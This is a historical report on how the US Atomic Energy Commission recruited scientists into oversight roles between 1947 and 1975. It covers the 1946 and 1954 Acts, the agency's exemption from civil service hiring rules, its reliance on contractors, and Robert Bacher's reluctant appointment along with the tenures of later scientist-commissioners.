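# How the early Atomic Energy Commission recruited scientists to oversee nuclear development

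## The Atomic Energy Commission and its four kinds of oversight role

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program from January 1947 to January 1975. It took over the plants and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the Army's secret wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, and its first task was to make more bombs. It also paid for basic research, supplied radioactive isotopes for medical use, developed reactors (machines that sustain and control a nuclear chain reaction) and, after 1954, licensed private companies to build their own reactors. In this report, "the Commission" means the five commissioners who headed the AEC, not the whole agency.

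Most scientists in the program built things, but a smaller number held oversight roles, in which they governed, advised on, reviewed or licensed nuclear work that others did. A few of these held regulatory roles, in which they could delay a project, attach conditions to it or advise against it on safety grounds. The AEC had to recruit all of its overseers from the small pool of people who understood the technology, and building bombs and reactors took priority. Whether able people were as drawn to restraining nuclear projects as to building them depends a good deal on which posts one counts.

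### From the Army to a civilian agency

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, left behind uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico and a research laboratory in Chicago. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), historians at the AEC's regulatory successor, found in *Controlling the Atom* that the program lost manpower and momentum in the year and a half between the end of the war and the transfer to the AEC. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), the AEC's official history, describes the establishment of 1947 as "little more than the remnants" of the wartime one.

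The AEC continued the Army's practice of paying contractors to run these sites. General Electric operated Hanford with its own employees, and the University of California operated Los Alamos. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the agency could not realistically have hired so many scientists and engineers itself without a long delay, and none of the commissioners felt strongly that it should. So nuclear scientists in 1947 typically worked for a company or a university. The agency itself was a small administrative staff, and scientists who joined it from a laboratory mostly went from doing the work to supervising it.

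A long political fight preceded the handover. In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which had grown out of War Department planning. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the wartime program, records that the leading scientists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer all found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many lower-ranking scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. According to *Scientists and public issues* (1982), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they were led by the physicist Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey, and they attacked the plan for a part-time commission on which military officers could sit. *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from the National WWII Museum, adds that under some conditions the president could also have given the two top full-time posts to officers,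 and that critics thought the bill's promises about peaceful uses were empty. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's history of the site, scientists at Oak Ridge also wanted to exchange research findings freely again now that the war was over.

The scientists organised, and the Federation of American Scientists dates its founding to November 1945. In *Our History*, the federation reports nearly 2,500 members by 1948 and describes itself as instrumental in the law that followed. Its account of its own influence should be read with some caution, but Mazuzan and Walker agree that protest from scientists and others stopped the bill's sponsors from rushing it through and led the Senate to set up a special committee. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, produced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

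Groves disliked McMahon's bill for its weak security provisions and its small military presence. *The Manhattan Project* notes that he also objected to requiring full-time commissioners, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. Congress kept the full-time requirement and gave the military a formal voice but not control. Truman signed the bill on August 1, 1946. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington for complete civilian control, called the compromise "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

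None of these objections concerned reactor safety. The scientists of 1945 and 1946 cared intensely about who would govern atomic energy and how much of it would stay secret, but that is poor evidence that they wanted to spend their time checking other people's reactor designs.

### What Congress created in 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the U.S. government the sole owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, ran this monopoly. The Act barred them from any other business or employment. A general manager handled daily administration, under looser pay and hiring rules than those of the ordinary civil service.

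For scientific advice, Congress adopted something closer to Groves's view of busy, eminent people. It created the General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine civilians whom the president appointed to six-year terms. They chose their own chairman and had to meet at least four times a year. The Act directed them to advise on "scientific and technical matters relating to materials, production, and research and development," and does not mention health and safety in that list. Another part of the Act lists the Commission's general powers, which included setting safety standards and creating further advisory boards as it saw fit.

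Two more bodies oversaw the Commission from outside. The Military Liaison Committee, made up of representatives of the War and Navy Departments, could protest a Commission decision on weapons to those departments' civilian secretaries, either of whom could take the protest to the president for a final ruling. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, handled all atomic legislation, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed." The Joint Committee had real power over the AEC, but its members were politicians, so they are outside the scope of this report.

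The Act named the common defense as the "paramount objective", and events pushed the agency further toward military work. Hewlett and Duncan's theme is the commissioners' shift from hoping for a peaceful atom to concluding that atomic energy would have to keep serving war. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and by the end of 1952 the AEC had an arsenal, a much larger production complex and about a dozen experimental or research reactors. Because the government owned every reactor, the AEC licensed only small users of isotopes, ores, equipment and patents. It had no central regulatory office. For reactor hazards it relied on a part-time panel, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, set up in June 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. The agency added a second panel, on reactor sites, in 1950 and merged the two into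 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) in 1953.

### One agency to promote and to regulate

By 1953 several electricity and chemical companies wanted to build reactors but were not allowed to own them. Electricity was not in short supply. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that officials acted mainly because they feared Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, but also because they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. President Eisenhower asked for a new law in February 1954 and signed it on August 30.

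The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms own reactors under license, though the government kept title to the fuel. It directed the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy, as far as defense and the health and safety of the public allowed. The AEC therefore had to persuade companies to adopt nuclear power and decide whether their reactors were safe enough to operate, while still running the weapons program. Walker and Wellock conclude, with hindsight, that the three duties proved incompatible in a single agency, and that the precedence the AEC gave to weapons and promotion slowly damaged its credibility on safety. Some members of the Joint Committee had considered separate agencies in 1954, but the shortage of technical people was one reason against them.

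Congress spent little time on the regulatory half of the job. Mazuzan and Walker found hardly any discussion of the dangers in the legislative history, though the Act repeatedly refers to public health and safety. Inside the agency, people worried mostly about too much regulation. Commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, told his colleagues in early 1955 that the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

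The AEC created its first full-time staff for reactor hazards in April 1955, and Congress wrote the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) into law in 1957. The AEC's double duty of developing and regulating nuclear energy lasted until President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. That law split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Both began work on January 19, 1975.

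### Four kinds of role

Between 1947 and 1975, then, a scientist could oversee nuclear work for the AEC in four quite different capacities.

| Role | Authority | Hours | Relation to building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Decided policy and, after 1954, held final authority over reactor licenses | Full-time, with no other employment | Directed the weapons and reactor programs |
| GAC member | Advised the Commission on materials, production and research | Part-time, at least four meetings a year | Advised on what to build and how |
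| Safety panel member | Advised on the hazards of particular reactors and sites | Part-time: twenty meetings of the main panel from 1947 to 1953, then seven in about a year to April 1955 | Examined designs that other people submitted |
| Regulatory staff | Wrote safety rules, assessed applications, inspected licensees | Full-time | Judged reactors from within an agency that also promoted them |

Commissioners and GAC members mostly steered a building program. Only the safety panels and the regulatory staff regulated in the modern sense.

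These roles do not correspond to rank. The commissioners had far more power than anyone on a safety panel, but they were regulators only some of the time. In the first years after 1954 they made the final decision on reactor permits and licenses themselves. Later, as Walker and Wellock note, they delegated those cases to panels drawn from an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board and kept the right to review a panel's ruling. Even under the new law, Mazuzan and Walker observe, the Commission would still spend most of its time building and testing weapons. The GAC is easier to misclassify because its members could and did say no. Under Oppenheimer's chairmanship they opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. That was advice about which weapons the country should have, which is very different from telling a laboratory that its reactor stood too close to a town. If a physicist joined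 the GAC to influence weapons policy, we learn little from that about the appeal of ruling on reactor safety. Counting Oppenheimer's committee as regulators makes the AEC look like an agency that recruited the best physicists in America to restrain nuclear technology, but there is much less evidence for that view without the committee.

The safety panels had no veto. The Commission welcomed their frank views on hazards but kept for itself the job of balancing safety against the rest of the program. Their advice still had a fixed place in the licensing procedure, which Walker and Wellock describe as it worked in the early years of the 1954 Act. A company that wanted a reactor submitted a safety analysis with details of the site, the design and the plan of operation. The regulatory staff reviewed it, the ACRS reviewed it independently, and both sent recommendations to the commissioners, who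 granted or refused a construction permit. Once the company had built the plant, the AEC had to find that it met the safety requirements before issuing a license to load fuel and operate.

The outcome of each of these steps depended heavily on the people involved. Reactor designs were too new and varied for general engineering standards, so the AEC judged applications case by case and would issue a construction permit while some safety questions were still open. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the ACRS, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment." The AEC was still writing its rules in the 1950s, so it could not rely on them to make up for poor hiring as a mature regulator can.

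### What counts as evidence of motive

It is much harder to establish why a scientist took a post than whether they took it. The best evidence of motive is what people wrote or said at the time, before they knew how things would turn out, such as letters accepting or declining an offer, testimony and minutes. It also helps to know who refused, how long those who accepted stayed, whether the part-timers turned up, and which posts stayed vacant while neighbouring posts in reactor development were filled.

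All of this evidence can mislead. A long vacancy may come from a slow security investigation rather than an unappealing job. Refusals leave fewer records than acceptances, since a person approached over lunch can say no without writing anything down. People may also give polite reasons instead of their real ones. The first engineer on Teller's panel resigned after one meeting and cited the pressure of other duties, but Mazuzan and Walker report that he had also told Teller he disagreed with the panel's whole method of reasoning about accidents that had never happened. He thought safeguards should rest on experience. He could have left for either reason or both.

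Later recollections are even weaker evidence, because the person remembering knows how things turned out and often wants to protect their own part in the story. Teller later wrote that his panel had been about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop, and that friends teased him about his assignment to the AEC's "Brake Department." He may well be right about the jokes, but he chaired the panel, the story makes him look brave, and it doesn't identify anyone who turned down a seat because of the panel's reputation. Alfonso Tammaro, the assistant general manager who took charge of the new reactor hazards staff in 1955, told the commissioners that he needed the extra responsibility "like I need a hole in the head." His remark is stronger evidence because he made it at the time of the decision, to the people who were giving him the job. Still, a busy official might have said the same about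 any new duty.

The main histories also have limits. Hewlett and Duncan worked for the AEC, and Mazuzan and Walker for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both pairs state that their employers did not interfere with their interpretations, and both had access to files that few outsiders could see. They also interviewed participants years afterwards, so a motive based on one of those interviews is a recollection, even when it appears in an official history.

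## Hiring and pay outside the civil service

Federal law normally restricted whom an agency could hire and what it could pay. Congress loosened those restrictions for the AEC in 1946, and the agency used this freedom widely in hiring but less in pay.

### The ordinary rules and the exemption

In 1946 most federal agencies hired through the Civil Service Commission, a separate body that dated from 1883. According to *United States Civil Service Commission*, an entry in a government manual, the founding law aimed to select people by "demonstrated relative fitness", without regard to religion or politics. In practice this meant open, competitive examinations. A copy of the civil service rules released by the CIA calls for tests of applicants' relative capacity for the job. The regulations reissued in the Federal Register (1947) included a part on formal education requirements for certain scientific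 and technical posts.

The Classification Act of 1923 sorted civil service posts into grades by their duties, and each grade had a pay range. An agency could not pay more than the top of that range, even if the best candidate had a better offer elsewhere. Under *Executive Order 9830*, which the Truman Library reproduces, the Civil Service Commission also inspected agencies' personnel work and could take back any authority it had delegated to them. Such a system works reasonably well for hiring several hundred similar clerks but is a clumsy way to hire one particular reactor physicist whom everyone in the field already knows.

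The 1946 Act required the AEC to appoint its employees under the civil service laws and pay them under the Classification Act, but it allowed that "personnel may be employed and their compensation fixed without regard to such laws" to the extent the Commission "deems such action necessary to the discharge of its ..." This was a weak condition because the Commission itself decided what was necessary. The clause did not require it to ask the Civil Service Commission first or to show that an ordinary search had failed. The AEC did have to provide a review for any employee it decided to dismiss, and the separate requirement for an FBI investigation of new employees still applied.

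The Senate committee that handled the bill said it was reluctant to depart from the civil service framework, but it thought the exemption essential if the AEC was to have enough flexibility and "personnel of the highest caliber." Judge Whitaker quoted the committee's report in a 1963 court opinion on the AEC's use of the exemption. Congress was stricter with its own staff. The same Act let the Joint Committee hire experts but capped their pay at the Classification Act rate for comparable work, so it could not outbid the AEC for a specialist who could check the AEC's work.

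### What the Act paid

For the most senior posts, Congress wrote the pay into the statute.

| Post | Pay under the 1946 Act | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of the Commission | $17,500 a year | President, with Senate consent |
| Each of the other four commissioners | $15,000 a year | President, with Senate consent |
| General manager | $15,000 a year | President, with Senate consent |
| Director of each of four divisions | $14,000 a year | The Commission |
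| GAC member | $50 for each day in meetings or conferences, plus expenses | President |

The four divisions required by law were Research, Production, Engineering and Military Application. None dealt mainly with safety or regulation, so a scientist attracted by the rank and salary of a statutory directorship in 1947 would have been applying to run part of the building program. The Commission soon added a Division of Biology and Medicine, which Congress had not required, and its work included protecting employees from radiation.

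GAC members earned $50 a day, equivalent to $13,000 over a working year of 260 days and only slightly less than a division director's salary. They served far fewer days than that. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) records that the full committee met eight times in 1947, for a total of 20 days. A member who attended every session would have earned $1,000, plus something more for subcommittee work. This supplemented his regular salary, which he could keep, and the Act relaxed some conflict-of-interest law for advisers. A commissioner earned $15,000 but had to give up every other job.

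Whether $15,000 was a raise or a cut depended on who took the job. Universities and companies set their own salaries and could improve an offer to keep someone. The AEC could not raise its top salaries, which were set by statute and could be changed only by Congress. A professor considering a seat on the Commission also had to consider that the salary would stop when the term ended, and that someone else might have taken the old post by then.

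The agency was unsure that its pay was high enough for the ranks below. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) notes that officials were studying the "adequacy of salaries", along with housing, retirement and professional working conditions, because so few people had experience in the field. They had set up a Committee on Scientific Personnel under F. W. Loomis, a physicist at the University of Illinois. Its recommendations that October covered salaries, promotion, tenure, hazard pay and the exchange of employees between institutions. However, the AEC had asked the committee about its research facilities, most of which contractors ran. The main early inquiry into what scientists wanted from a nuclear job therefore dealt much more with researchers than with the officials who would supervise them.

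### A separate merit system

The AEC took two years to settle how it would use the exemption. Physics Today's *AEC News* (1949) describes a series of temporary personnel arrangements until then. In the spring of 1948, according to the AEC's minutes, the commissioners approved a staff plan to create "scientific and technical" positions that would be "excepted", meaning outside the competitive civil service. By the end of November, Carleton Shugg, the deputy general manager, had informed the Civil Service Commission that the AEC had "exempted all of its positions from the competitive civil service." The change took effect on January 9, 1949, and applied to purchasing assistants as well as physicists.

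Ordinary examinations probably would not have prevented the AEC from finding purchasing assistants. The agency may have preferred one personnel system to two, which is a reasonable administrative motive but a loose reading of "necessary." The question reached court because of a purchasing employee who had joined the government in 1942 and had permanent civil service status when the AEC converted his job. The agency suspended him in 1954, reinstated him the following year, and then denied that he had the civil service rights he needed to claim his lost salary. Whitaker ruled for the employee, holding that the Act let the AEC hire new people outside the civil service laws but not take away rights that existing employees had already earned. He added that even a blanket exemption for future hires would have "stretched to the limit the leeway given it." The ruling came nearly fifteen years after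 the change, too late to affect early recruiting, and it did not change the AEC's power over new appointments.

In daily operation, the new system worked much like the old one and kept most civil service protections. Physics Today reported that the AEC would keep its existing pay scales and match the leave and retirement benefits of other federal employees. The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) printed a fuller statement of the policy, adopted in November 1950. Managers were to fill each job with the best-qualified person available, ignore political affiliation and honor the legal preference for veterans. Anyone facing discharge would be told the reasons and could reply and appeal. An Atomic Energy Commission field-office report from 1952 or later describes thirty days' notice before discharge and a further appeal to the Civil Service Commission under the veterans' preference law.

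Pay is where Congress pulled the AEC back toward the ordinary rules. The 1950 policy set most salaries in line with the Classification Act of 1949, and it gave the reason: the appropriation act for the year required this. Congress had granted freedom over pay in one law and then limited it through another, the law that supplied the money. The main exception was for "certain scientific and technical positions" that the Commission found it had to exempt. For these the AEC set salaries after considering what other government bodies and private organizations paid for similar work. (It also set manual workers' wages by local rates.)

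For oversight roles, this exception was the most important part of the system. The policy's wording did not limit the higher salaries to people who built reactors, so an engineer who reviewed reactor hazards could have qualified as easily as one who designed reactors. Civil service pay scales can explain at most part of any later difficulty in hiring safety reviewers, because by 1950 the AEC could legally exceed them for a reviewer it judged worth the exception. Hewlett and Duncan observe that by the end of 1952 the AEC was no longer unique among government agencies in its independence and special status. Its personnel rules fit that pattern, though it remained unusual in a few respects, including scientific salaries.

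### About ten contractor employees for each government one

The hiring exemption applied only to the AEC's own employees, who were a small part of the workforce. According to the AEC's July 1947 report, the agency had 4,133 employees on May 31, and its contractors had about 37,400 more people working on its projects. Roughly half of the AEC's employees were at Oak Ridge, and fewer than 200 were in Washington. More than 900 officers and enlisted men also worked for the agency.

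In the next report, in February 1948, the Atomic Energy Commission counted about 500 people in Washington and 4,800 in the field, compared with roughly 55,000 contractor employees. These figures may not be exactly comparable with those in the earlier report, since they included some military staff. Over the whole of 1947, the government workforce fell by about 1,100 while the contractor workforce grew by about 14,000. In January 1951 the Commission put contractor employment at about 65,000.

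The ten-to-one ratio of contractor to AEC employees somewhat exaggerates the imbalance in expertise. About 18,000 of the contractor employees at the end of 1947 were construction workers, and without them the ratio falls to about seven to one. Many of the AEC's own employees were not technical staff either, since its field offices needed auditors, contract administrators and security staff.

Excluding construction workers, contractors employed about 35,000 to 40,000 people from 1947 to 1950, but the makeup of this workforce changed. Better technology and the closing of some processes cut the workforce of the two uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge from about 15,000 to fewer than 6,000. Over the same period, contractor employment rose from about 2,000 to more than 5,000 under the Chicago office, and from about 100 to more than 1,500 at Schenectady, where General Electric was developing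 reactors. Contractors were replacing plant operators with research and development staff, so the work the AEC had to supervise became more technical.

Officials had chosen this arrangement, and their advisers encouraged it. An early advisory board under John Loofbourow, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reminded the AEC that it was "purchasing management from its contractors" and would waste public money by duplicating that management, for example by passing judgment on individual contractor salaries. Loomis's committee agreed. The AEC did keep some control over the general level of pay. The AEC field-office report mentions a contract appendix, open to audit, that listed job classes and pay rates. The contractor chose whom to hire within those limits.

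By mid-1947 the AEC had also begun to guarantee three years' salary for key scientists under certain research contracts, to help contractors attract and keep top people. This was sensible for a program that needed research done, but it also strengthened the contractors, who were the AEC's main competitors for staff. A physicist could work on nuclear energy at a contractor's laboratory, with colleagues, equipment and a guaranteed salary, without becoming a federal employee.

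The drawback of this arrangement appeared when the AEC had to check its contractors' work. The 1946 Act required companies producing fissionable material for the AEC to accept "frequent inspection by employees of the Commission" and to follow its safety rules. To be useful, inspectors had to understand the plants, but the AEC's 1951 account of its field staffs lists mostly managerial duties, such as enforcing contract terms, helping with budgets, auditing accounts and reviewing progress. The agency was well equipped for financial oversight. Its major operating contractors submitted monthly statements, AEC auditors examined their books, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, kept its own staff at each major site. In basic research, by contrast, the AEC set spending limits for broad fields such as "neutron physics" and let the laboratory director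 choose the investigations. An accountant could prepare to audit a plutonium plant by auditing other factories, but the only reactors on which a safety inspector could have learned the job were those the program itself had built.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also drew on outside experts. In 1947 it appointed a board of twelve to give an independent view of safety and industrial health, and it lists none of them as its own employee. Most came from universities, insurance, industry and public safety organizations. One member, Herbert Parker, worked in General Electric's medical department at Hanford, so he was helping to review a program in which his employer ran the plutonium plant. His knowledge of radiation hazards at a working site would have been very difficult to find elsewhere.

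In December 1949 the agency placed a recruiting specialist in Washington to help fill jobs on its own staff that were too important for a local search. The specialist asked other field offices for names and, if necessary, approached universities and professional societies. Contractors could also use the service, though the AEC reported in 1951 that the service had so far done more for government jobs than for contractors' jobs.

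The AEC's dependence on contractors eventually extended to licensing. In a review of the agency's practices under the 1954 Act, GAO found contractor-supplied employees in the AEC's regulatory arm evaluating the safety of license applications. They did the same work as AEC employees, for the same hours and under federal supervisors. Either limits on the size of the federal staff or a shortage of willing recruits could explain this.

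## Persuading physicists to become full-time commissioners

Scientists gave up more to join the Commission than to take any other oversight role, because commissioners could hold no other job. A professor had to leave his laboratory and students for a political appointment that might last only a few years. Robert Bacher, a 41-year-old nuclear physicist at Cornell University, was the first to do so, although he did not want the job. He was the only scientist among the original five commissioners.

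### How Washington recruited Robert Bacher

Bacher had returned to Cornell in January 1946 after two and a half years at Los Alamos, where he led the experimental physics division and later the division that engineered the plutonium bomb. At Cornell he was directing a new nuclear laboratory and planning a 300-million-volt synchrotron, which would accelerate electrons around a ring. He also spent much of that summer in New York, advising the American delegation to the United Nations on whether international inspectors could control atomic weapons. The physicist Hans Bethe joked that Bacher's week had eight days, half at Cornell and half in New York (Whaling, 2009, *Robert F. Bacher*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences).

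In October Bacher got a call from David Lilienthal, the former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency, who had agreed to chair the new Commission. Bacher told him straight away that he didn't want to join, but Lilienthal insisted that he at least come and talk, and sent a government plane. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, had strongly endorsed Bacher. In Caltech's *Robert F. Bacher Oral History Interview*, recorded between 1981 and 1983, Bacher said that Clark Clifford, an aide to President Truman, was in charge of assembling the Commission. The other four members had already accepted, and none was a scientist. Officials told Bacher that if he refused, the Commission would have no scientist at all. He called this "a pretty rough way to twist my arm", because they knew how strongly he felt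 about it.

The claim that Washington had given up looking may have been a bluff. In *Robert Bacher*, a 1986 American Institute of Physics interview, Bacher admitted he still did not know whether it was true. He had later worked out that officials first approached several senior leaders of the wartime research effort, whom he did not name, and could not persuade any of them to stay in Washington longer. James Conant, the Harvard president who had helped direct the bomb project, fits the description, but so do others, and Bacher's recollection is not enough to show that Conant refused a seat.

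Bacher went home to consult his wife and Bethe, as well as Cornell's president and a few others. He had to decide quickly. Truman announced all five commissioners on October 28, according to a press conference transcript at the Truman Library (1946).

Bacher always gave the same reason for accepting. He had seen government agencies fail because they placed their technical people three or four levels below the officials who made policy, and he wanted science represented at the top. Hewlett and Duncan gave this explanation in 1972, well before either interview. All of these accounts come long after the event, but another decision Bacher made that autumn supports them. Lee DuBridge, the new president of Caltech, had offered him the chairmanship of its division of physics, mathematics and astronomy, and he had declined because of his commitments at Cornell. A few weeks later, the prospect of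 a Commission without a scientist persuaded him to leave Cornell.

Leaving Cornell was hard for Bacher because the laboratory he directed had barely started. He also had to move his children, aged ten and eight, to Washington, which he thought was bad for their education. Whaling writes that he resigned from Cornell, but Bacher recalled in 1986 that he kept his professorship and gave up only the directorship. Robert Wilson, another Los Alamos physicist, soon took over the laboratory, and Bacher later felt it would be awkward to return.

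Bacher had also been reluctant to join Los Alamos in 1943. He first declined, partly because nobody had made clear what he would do there. J. Robert Oppenheimer replied within two days, offering him the direction of experimental physics, a seat on the laboratory's governing board and considerable freedom in choosing engineers. Bacher accepted, but wrote in his acceptance that he would resign on the day the laboratory became a military one. Oppenheimer had persuaded him by offering a well-defined job, whereas the argument that persuaded him in 1946 concerned who would govern nuclear development.

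### The confirmation hearings of 1947

The five commissioners began work in November 1946, before the Senate had confirmed them. The Senate members of the Joint Committee held public hearings from January 27, 1947, until early March.

Lilienthal faced most of the hostility. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, whom he had once stopped from using the TVA for patronage, tried for weeks to prove that Lilienthal had headed a communist cell at the TVA. Senator Robert Taft, a Republican leader, called him too "soft" on communism and the Soviet Union. Hewlett and Duncan also find anti-Semitism in the opposition to him. Bacher had a much easier time. He assured the senators that he saw the need to work closely with the armed forces, and that he had not joined the scientists who protested in 1946 against giving the military a formal voice.

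On March 10 the committee approved Bacher by 8 votes to 0 and Lilienthal by 8 to 1. Whaling writes that the other commissioners were approved quickly while the questioning of Lilienthal dragged on, but Hewlett and Duncan write, in a more detailed account, that the committee voted on all of the commissioners that day. The fight over Lilienthal then moved to the full Senate and lasted into April.

Confirmation took up most of the commissioners' attention in the first three months of 1947, although they were already legally responsible for the whole nuclear program. At one point Lilienthal was so exhausted that he had to lie down in his office at intervals. Bacher remembered that the other commissioners, if they were in Washington, felt they should attend whenever Lilienthal had to appear. He later thought this was probably a mistake because it held up their work.

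Arthur Vandenberg, the Senate's president pro tempore, feared that rejecting Lilienthal would cause "the wholesale retirement of our scientists from our atomic organization." The Senate confirmed Lilienthal, so his prediction was never tested. The hearings showed future candidates that the job could be unpleasant, but they are weaker evidence that this kept scientists away, since the attacks concerned the chairman's politics and the one scientist among the nominees was confirmed without a vote against him.

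### Bacher's thirty months in office

Lilienthal persuaded his colleagues that every commissioner should be informed on all policy questions and that none should specialize. In practice, Bacher took on technical jobs that the others could not do. On a tour of Los Alamos in November 1946, he learned that for several months the laboratory had been unable to make a critical part of the bomb. He returned over New Year to check the stock of bomb material. For two days he pointed to containers in the vaults, had someone find the matching inventory card, and tested what was inside. He identified enriched uranium with a particle counter, and plutonium by its weight and its heat in his hand. He doubted anyone had made such a check before. When he briefed Truman on the stockpile in April, he supplied the number of weapons from memory because the commissioners had left it out of the written report.

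Bacher also acted as the scientists' representative. He knew far more of them than his colleagues did and played a large part in choosing the first General Advisory Committee. Hewlett and Duncan describe how Louis Ridenour, a graduate dean at the University of Illinois, used his friendship with Bacher to press the Commission to send radioisotopes to researchers abroad. Bacher insisted that the AEC's first budget include several million dollars for basic research and offered to defend the item himself in the budget hearings. He recalled that defending it took about twenty minutes. The AEC did not yet have the staff to distribute the money, so it gave the funds to the Office of Naval Research to spend on that office's own research contracts. Bacher also helped persuade James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Telephone Laboratories, to become the AEC's first director of research.

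Bacher thought that reports became distorted as they passed up through an organization, so he spent the summer of 1947 based at Los Alamos. There he learned that the weapon designers knew more about one aspect of design than he had realized, enough to increase the number of bombs. He telegraphed his colleagues, who ordered the change almost immediately. The following spring he spent three weeks on a ship at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, in charge of bomb tests. The AEC's lawyers had advised that the Commission could not delegate its authority to use up fissionable material, but that one commissioner could act for all five. "They all looked around at me," he recalled. He spent that summer at Brookhaven, the AEC's new research laboratory on Long Island.

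Bacher had agreed to stay for a little under two years. When Truman asked him in 1948 to serve another term, he accepted on the understanding that he might leave before it ended. He was worn out after very little vacation since the start of the war. Truman tried to keep him, but Bacher left early in May 1949. DuBridge had renewed the Caltech offer, and Bacher accepted on condition that the institute start a new program in high-energy physics, where he went on to build another accelerator.

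Two weeks later Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican who had chaired the 1947 hearings, accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement." Bacher flew back from a family vacation in northern Michigan to testify. He thought the charges were baseless and that it was unfair to put his successor through this only days after he took office.

### Smyth, Libby and von Neumann

Bacher's successor was Henry DeWolf Smyth, the head of physics at Princeton, who had written the Army's official account of the bomb project in 1945. Bacher recommended him to Lilienthal after consulting the General Advisory Committee, so the Commission's scientific advisers had some say in who filled its scientific seat. Smyth served for more than five years. In the autumn of 1949 he sided with Lilienthal against an immediate program to build the hydrogen bomb, but he stayed on the Commission while it built one. He resigned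 in September 1954, three months after casting the Commission's only vote in favor of Oppenheimer's clearance, and returned to Princeton.

Willard Libby, a University of Chicago chemist who had developed radiocarbon dating, joined the commission within days of Smyth's departure. He had already served for four years on its General Advisory Committee. He kept up some research at the Carnegie Institution in Washington while a commissioner, which suggests that he never meant to leave science for administration. In 1959 he moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, and the next year he won the Nobel Prize in chemistry.

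John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, joined in March 1955. He too came from the General Advisory Committee, and he had worked on the design of the plutonium bomb during the war. Bacher and Smyth had each been the only scientist on the Commission, but now there were two, and both signed the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Twentieth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1956). By then von Neumann was gravely ill with cancer, which doctors had found within months of his arrival. He died in office in February 1957.

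### How long the scientists stayed

Three more scientists joined between 1959 and 1961. The table leaves out commissioners trained as engineers, such as T. Keith Glennan and Robert E. Wilson, who came from university administration and business.

| Commissioner | Field | Previous post | Service | Years | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Bacher | Physics | Laboratory director, Cornell | Nov. 1946 to May 1949 | 2.5 | Division chairman, Caltech |
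| Henry Smyth | Physics | Department chairman, Princeton | May 1949 to Sept. 1954 | 5.3 | Professor, Princeton |
| Willard Libby | Chemistry | Professor, Chicago | Oct. 1954 to June 1959 | 4.7 | Professor, UCLA |
| John von Neumann | Mathematics | Professor, Institute for Advanced Study | March 1955 to Feb. 1957 | 1.9 | Died in office |
| John Williams | Physics | Director of research, AEC | Aug. 1959 to June 1960 | 0.9 | Professor, Minnesota |
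| Glenn Seaborg | Chemistry | Chancellor, Berkeley | March 1961 to Aug. 1971 | 10.5 | Professor, Berkeley |
| Leland Haworth | Physics | Director, Brookhaven | April 1961 to June 1963 | 2.2 | Director, National Science Foundation |

The seven served an average of 4.0 years, but Seaborg accounts for more than a third of the total. Without him the average is 2.9 years. The median for all seven is 2.5 years, which is how long Bacher served. A full term was five years, and only Smyth and Seaborg served that long. None of the seven went on to another job in nuclear regulation.

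After Williams's short stay, the Commission had no research scientist from July 1960 until Seaborg arrived the following March. The closest was Wilson, a chemical engineer who had run an oil company. Bacher had joined to prevent a similar situation.

Seaborg, who had led the discovery of plutonium and sat on the first General Advisory Committee, was the first scientist to chair the Commission. In the introduction to his journal, he explains that President Kennedy first appointed him for the two and a half years left in his predecessor's term. Kennedy reappointed him in 1963 for a full five years, and President Johnson later reappointed him for another term. Scientists may stay longer in posts with more authority, but Seaborg's case alone is not enough to show this.

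### Their motives

The wish to keep science represented is well documented only for Bacher. It is hard to separate from a sense of duty, which he had also shown when he dropped his work at Cornell in the summer of 1946 to help the overloaded delegation in New York. Loyalty to Lilienthal probably explains why he stayed longer than planned and came back to testify, but it can't explain why he joined, since he hardly knew Lilienthal then.

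Influence over research is a plausible motive for any of these physicists. Bacher certainly used his position to get money for basic science, which shows that he valued it once in office but not that he joined for that reason. Ambition does not explain his decision well. He gave up a laboratory to join, and he already had the Caltech offer before he sat on the Commission, so he did not need the seat to advance his career.

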